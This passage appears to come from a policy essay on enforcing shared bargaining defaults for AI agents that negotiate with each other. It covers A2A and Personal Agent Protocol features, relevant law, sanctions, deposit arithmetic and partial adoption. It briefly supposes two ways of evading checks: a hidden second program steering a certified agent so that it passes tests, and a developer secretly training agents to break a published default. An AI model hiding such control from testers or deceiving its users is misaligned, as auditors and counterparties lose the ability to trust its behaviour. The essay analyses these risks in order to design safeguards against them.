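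Instructions are harder to check. The processor could include them in the fingerprint, but principals all give different instructions, so testers would have no approved version to compare them with. A second program that nobody has attested might also control the certified agent. B's agent could then pass every check even though the second program determined when it refused.

It would be simpler for the marketplace, rather than the model, to apply the leftover rule, using a short program that anyone could read. Albayaydh and Zhao built something close to this, a checker that sits between two agents, returns any message that breaks the protocol's rules, flags suspicious ones and logs everything. In their two-goods test, the checker made results more consistent but hardly changed the average value of the deals.

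A checker like this can also determine the split by accident. One of Albayaydh and Zhao's written rules is that the shares in both agents' latest proposals can't add up to more than the whole. If the checker applied this rule literally and A opened with a claim of 58.8 hours, it would reject any reply in which B claimed more than 41.2, so whoever spoke first would win. Another rule requires an agent to give a reason if it offers itself a worse deal twice in a row, although negotiators normally concede this way. Developers should read a message format closely before adopting it, even if it looks neutral.

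### What today's agent protocols cover

Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026, and in August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which manages several open agent standards under the Linux Foundation. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* reduces the protocol to four objects: a card that describes an agent and how to reach it, a task, the messages about that task, and the task's output. Neither agent can see which model the other runs on, let alone which bargaining norm it follows.

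A2A allows negotiation but has no rule for ending it. According to Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, a task can pause until the other side supplies more information, which lets agents bargain partway through a job. A task can also end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. If A and B reach a stalemate, the task can end as failed, but A2A doesn't determine who gets the hours.

Some of A2A's features would still help enforcers. An agent can sign its card to show that nobody has altered it, but as Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0*, a client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the signature. The project also has tools that test whether agents conform to the specification, but they don't test how agents bargain. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* includes a field for the protocol extensions an agent supports, and Albayaydh and Zhao propose their bargaining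 format as such an extension. A developer could also declare a fallback there. This would only be a promise, but the signature would make it harder to deny later.

Anyone trying to work out why a negotiation failed would find useful information missing from the record. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, found that A2A didn't carry the identity of the person asking a question, or enough about an answer's origins for a second person to check it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*.

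The A2A protocol is far more widely supported than used. More than 150 organisations back it, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their cloud services, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). But Dougherty (2026), in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, recommends the protocol while conceding that usage remains low and that advanced multi-agent work still takes place on a single machine. Rijo reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it. APIs.io's directory, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, lists 421 providers that publish a card, but only 258 of them pass every check of the card's structure. Since nearly four in ten get a public and fairly simple format wrong, compliance with a bargaining rule would probably be lower.

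The Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, covers dealings between one person's agent and a company. Meta leads it with Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. A company publishes a file describing how agents can connect and what they can do, and customers choose which permissions to give their agents. An airline, for example, might let any agent search for flights but require the customer's approval for a purchase. The outline on the protocol's website covers discovery, sign-in, permissions, conversations and extensions, but not how to divide gains or end a stalemate.

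Poppy has reportedly spread quickly. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) relays Sierra's announcement that every Shopify store publishes the file automatically, that Meta's agent Muse looks for the file on every site it visits, and that more than 100 partners have joined. Four days after the release of version 1.0, PyTorchKR checked three Shopify stores and Mercury, a financial technology company. All four still published version 0.4, which an agent built only for 1.0 can't use. Signed approvals, which could give an auditor proof of what a principal had agreed to, are planned but not yet available.

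*Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (poppy.md, 2026) compares seven other protocols. It lists functions for identity, consent, messages, shopping and payment, but none for dividing a gain. Companies such as Stripe and Shopify also support both Poppy and a rival protocol run by Visa, according to *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026). A bargaining extension to one protocol might therefore never reach agents that meet through another.

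### How far the law reaches

A pact between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would not bind Alibaba in China or Mistral in France. Governments could in principle bind them all, but few of the relevant laws and standards focus on who gets what in a bargain.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched an initiative on AI agent standards in February 2026. It focuses on security, identity and whether agents from different companies can work together. Its standards are voluntary and it doesn't cover bargaining behaviour, though it could produce the identity checks that a bargaining rule would need.

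The EU's AI Act covers little of how AI systems bargain. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those powers enforce duties on matters such as documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, systemic risk. A model's habit of claiming 58.8 hours instead of 50 does not breach any of these duties. A default that caused deadlocks across an entire market might count as a systemic risk, but that would be a strained interpretation. The Act also bans AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm. This ban would cover some pressure tactics against consumers, but not ordinary stubbornness, and it would rarely apply when two companies' agents negotiate.

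Chinese law comes closer to regulating the terms of a deal. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, forbid companies from using algorithms to charge consumers unreasonably different prices based on their habits, and its personal information law contains a similar ban. A seller's agent that charged more to people who seldom haggle could break both. Neither law sets a division principle or a fallback, and both apply much less to bargaining between companies.

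In 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting, which takes effect only in countries that enact it. Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid merely because software made it, and an automated system's actions normally bind the person who uses the system, even if the result surprises them. It also offers an exception for cases where the other side knew, or should have known, that the user couldn't have expected the result. If a fault made A give B 70 hours for nothing, B might not be able to hold A's principal to the deal. The model law helps determine who is bound by a deal, but not which deal agents should make. If the agents deadlock, there is no contract to enforce unless their principals had already agreed to a fallback.

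Any of these regimes would be hard to enforce on open-weight models, because anyone can download, retrain and run them privately. The developer can't recall those copies, update their defaults or see how they bargain. A licence could forbid changes to the bargaining default, but the developer would rarely learn of a breach. European law doesn't close this gap. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model usually takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Teaching an agent to hold out for a better deal would use a tiny fraction of that. A rule that binds only developers will therefore miss many agents, but a marketplace or a customer can impose a rule on any agent it deals with.

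### What a breach would cost

| Sanction | Who imposes it | What they need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to deal | The counterpart | A quick and reliable sign of a breach | The refusing principal loses the deal too, and a joint promise to refuse may break competition law |
| Loss of certification | A testing body | Repeatable test results | It hurts only where customers or marketplaces ask for a certificate |
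| Contract liability | The marketplace or the injured principal | A clear clause and a log | Most single losses are too small to pursue |
| Public penalty | A regulator | A law, or a public promise that the company broke | It is slow and hard to enforce abroad |

A regulator can sometimes enforce a bargaining default without a law about bargaining. The FTC can act against American companies that deceive their customers. In 2012 it settled charges that Facebook had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. A developer that published a bargaining default and secretly trained its agents to ignore it would run a similar risk. That risk gives developers a reason to publish vague rules, because a regulator can't easily prove that a company broke a promise to be fair.

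Contracts are probably the best way to enforce a shared default across borders. A marketplace can require every deployer to accept its fallback and to send disputes to arbitration. More than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which obliges their courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards. But no one will start an international arbitration over 33 hours of computing time, so the marketplace could take a deposit instead.

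The deposit needed to deter a breach depends on how often the marketplace catches one. If B ignores the leftover rule and holds out until A gives way, it gets 66.7 hours instead of 41.2, a gain of 25.5. If the marketplace catches one such breach in ten, the deposit must be worth more than 255 hours, over two and a half times the amount in dispute. If it catches half, just over 51 hours is enough. Better logs would help the marketplace catch more breaches and so allow smaller deposits. This would help small firms, which are the least able to leave large deposits with every marketplace they use.

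None of this settles who pays when an agent breaks a rule by mistake. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, observes that Poppy can determine which agents a company lets in, but not who is liable for their errors. A marketplace that wanted its fallback to work would have to assign that liability in its terms of use. The deployer is the obvious choice, since it knows what instructions it gave and can seek compensation from the developer if the fault was in the model.

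### When only some companies join

Suppose agents meet at random and a fallback applies only when both have adopted it. If 30 per cent of agents adopt the fallback, it covers 9 per cent of negotiations. Coverage rises to 25 per cent at 50 per cent adoption and 64 per cent at 80 per cent adoption. The first company to join gains nothing until another follows, so each has a reason to wait. A marketplace can avoid this slow start by requiring the fallback, which then covers every negotiation there from the first day.

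A conditional fallback also puts early adopters at very little disadvantage, since their agents bargain with outsiders as they did before. An unconditional one would let outsiders claim more and leave adopters with less, so an adopter has to confirm that its counterpart has really joined. Copying a line from another agent's card is easy, and principals whose agents accept such claims without checking would be the most exposed.

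Even members could run into trouble if their agents use different versions of the rule. If A's version applies the fallback after three rounds without movement and B's waits for five, A may act on the fallback while B is still negotiating. Such mismatches are likely because updates don't arrive everywhere at once. Ghumare notes that the JavaScript toolkit for A2A reached version 1.0 four months after the specification did. Agents could reduce the problem by declaring which versions they support before they start and using the newest one they share. A2A cards already let them do this for messages.

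The refusals that protect a default from tough agents might also affect every company or person whose agent lacks a certificate, even if that agent would have bargained reasonably. Small developers might be unable to pay for thousands of test negotiations after every update, and people who run their own copy of an open-weight model may have nobody to certify it. Neely advises executives who are considering Poppy to ask whether an uncertified agent could still reach them. A marketplace could allow this by admitting any agent whose principal accepts the fallback for that one deal and leaves a deposit.
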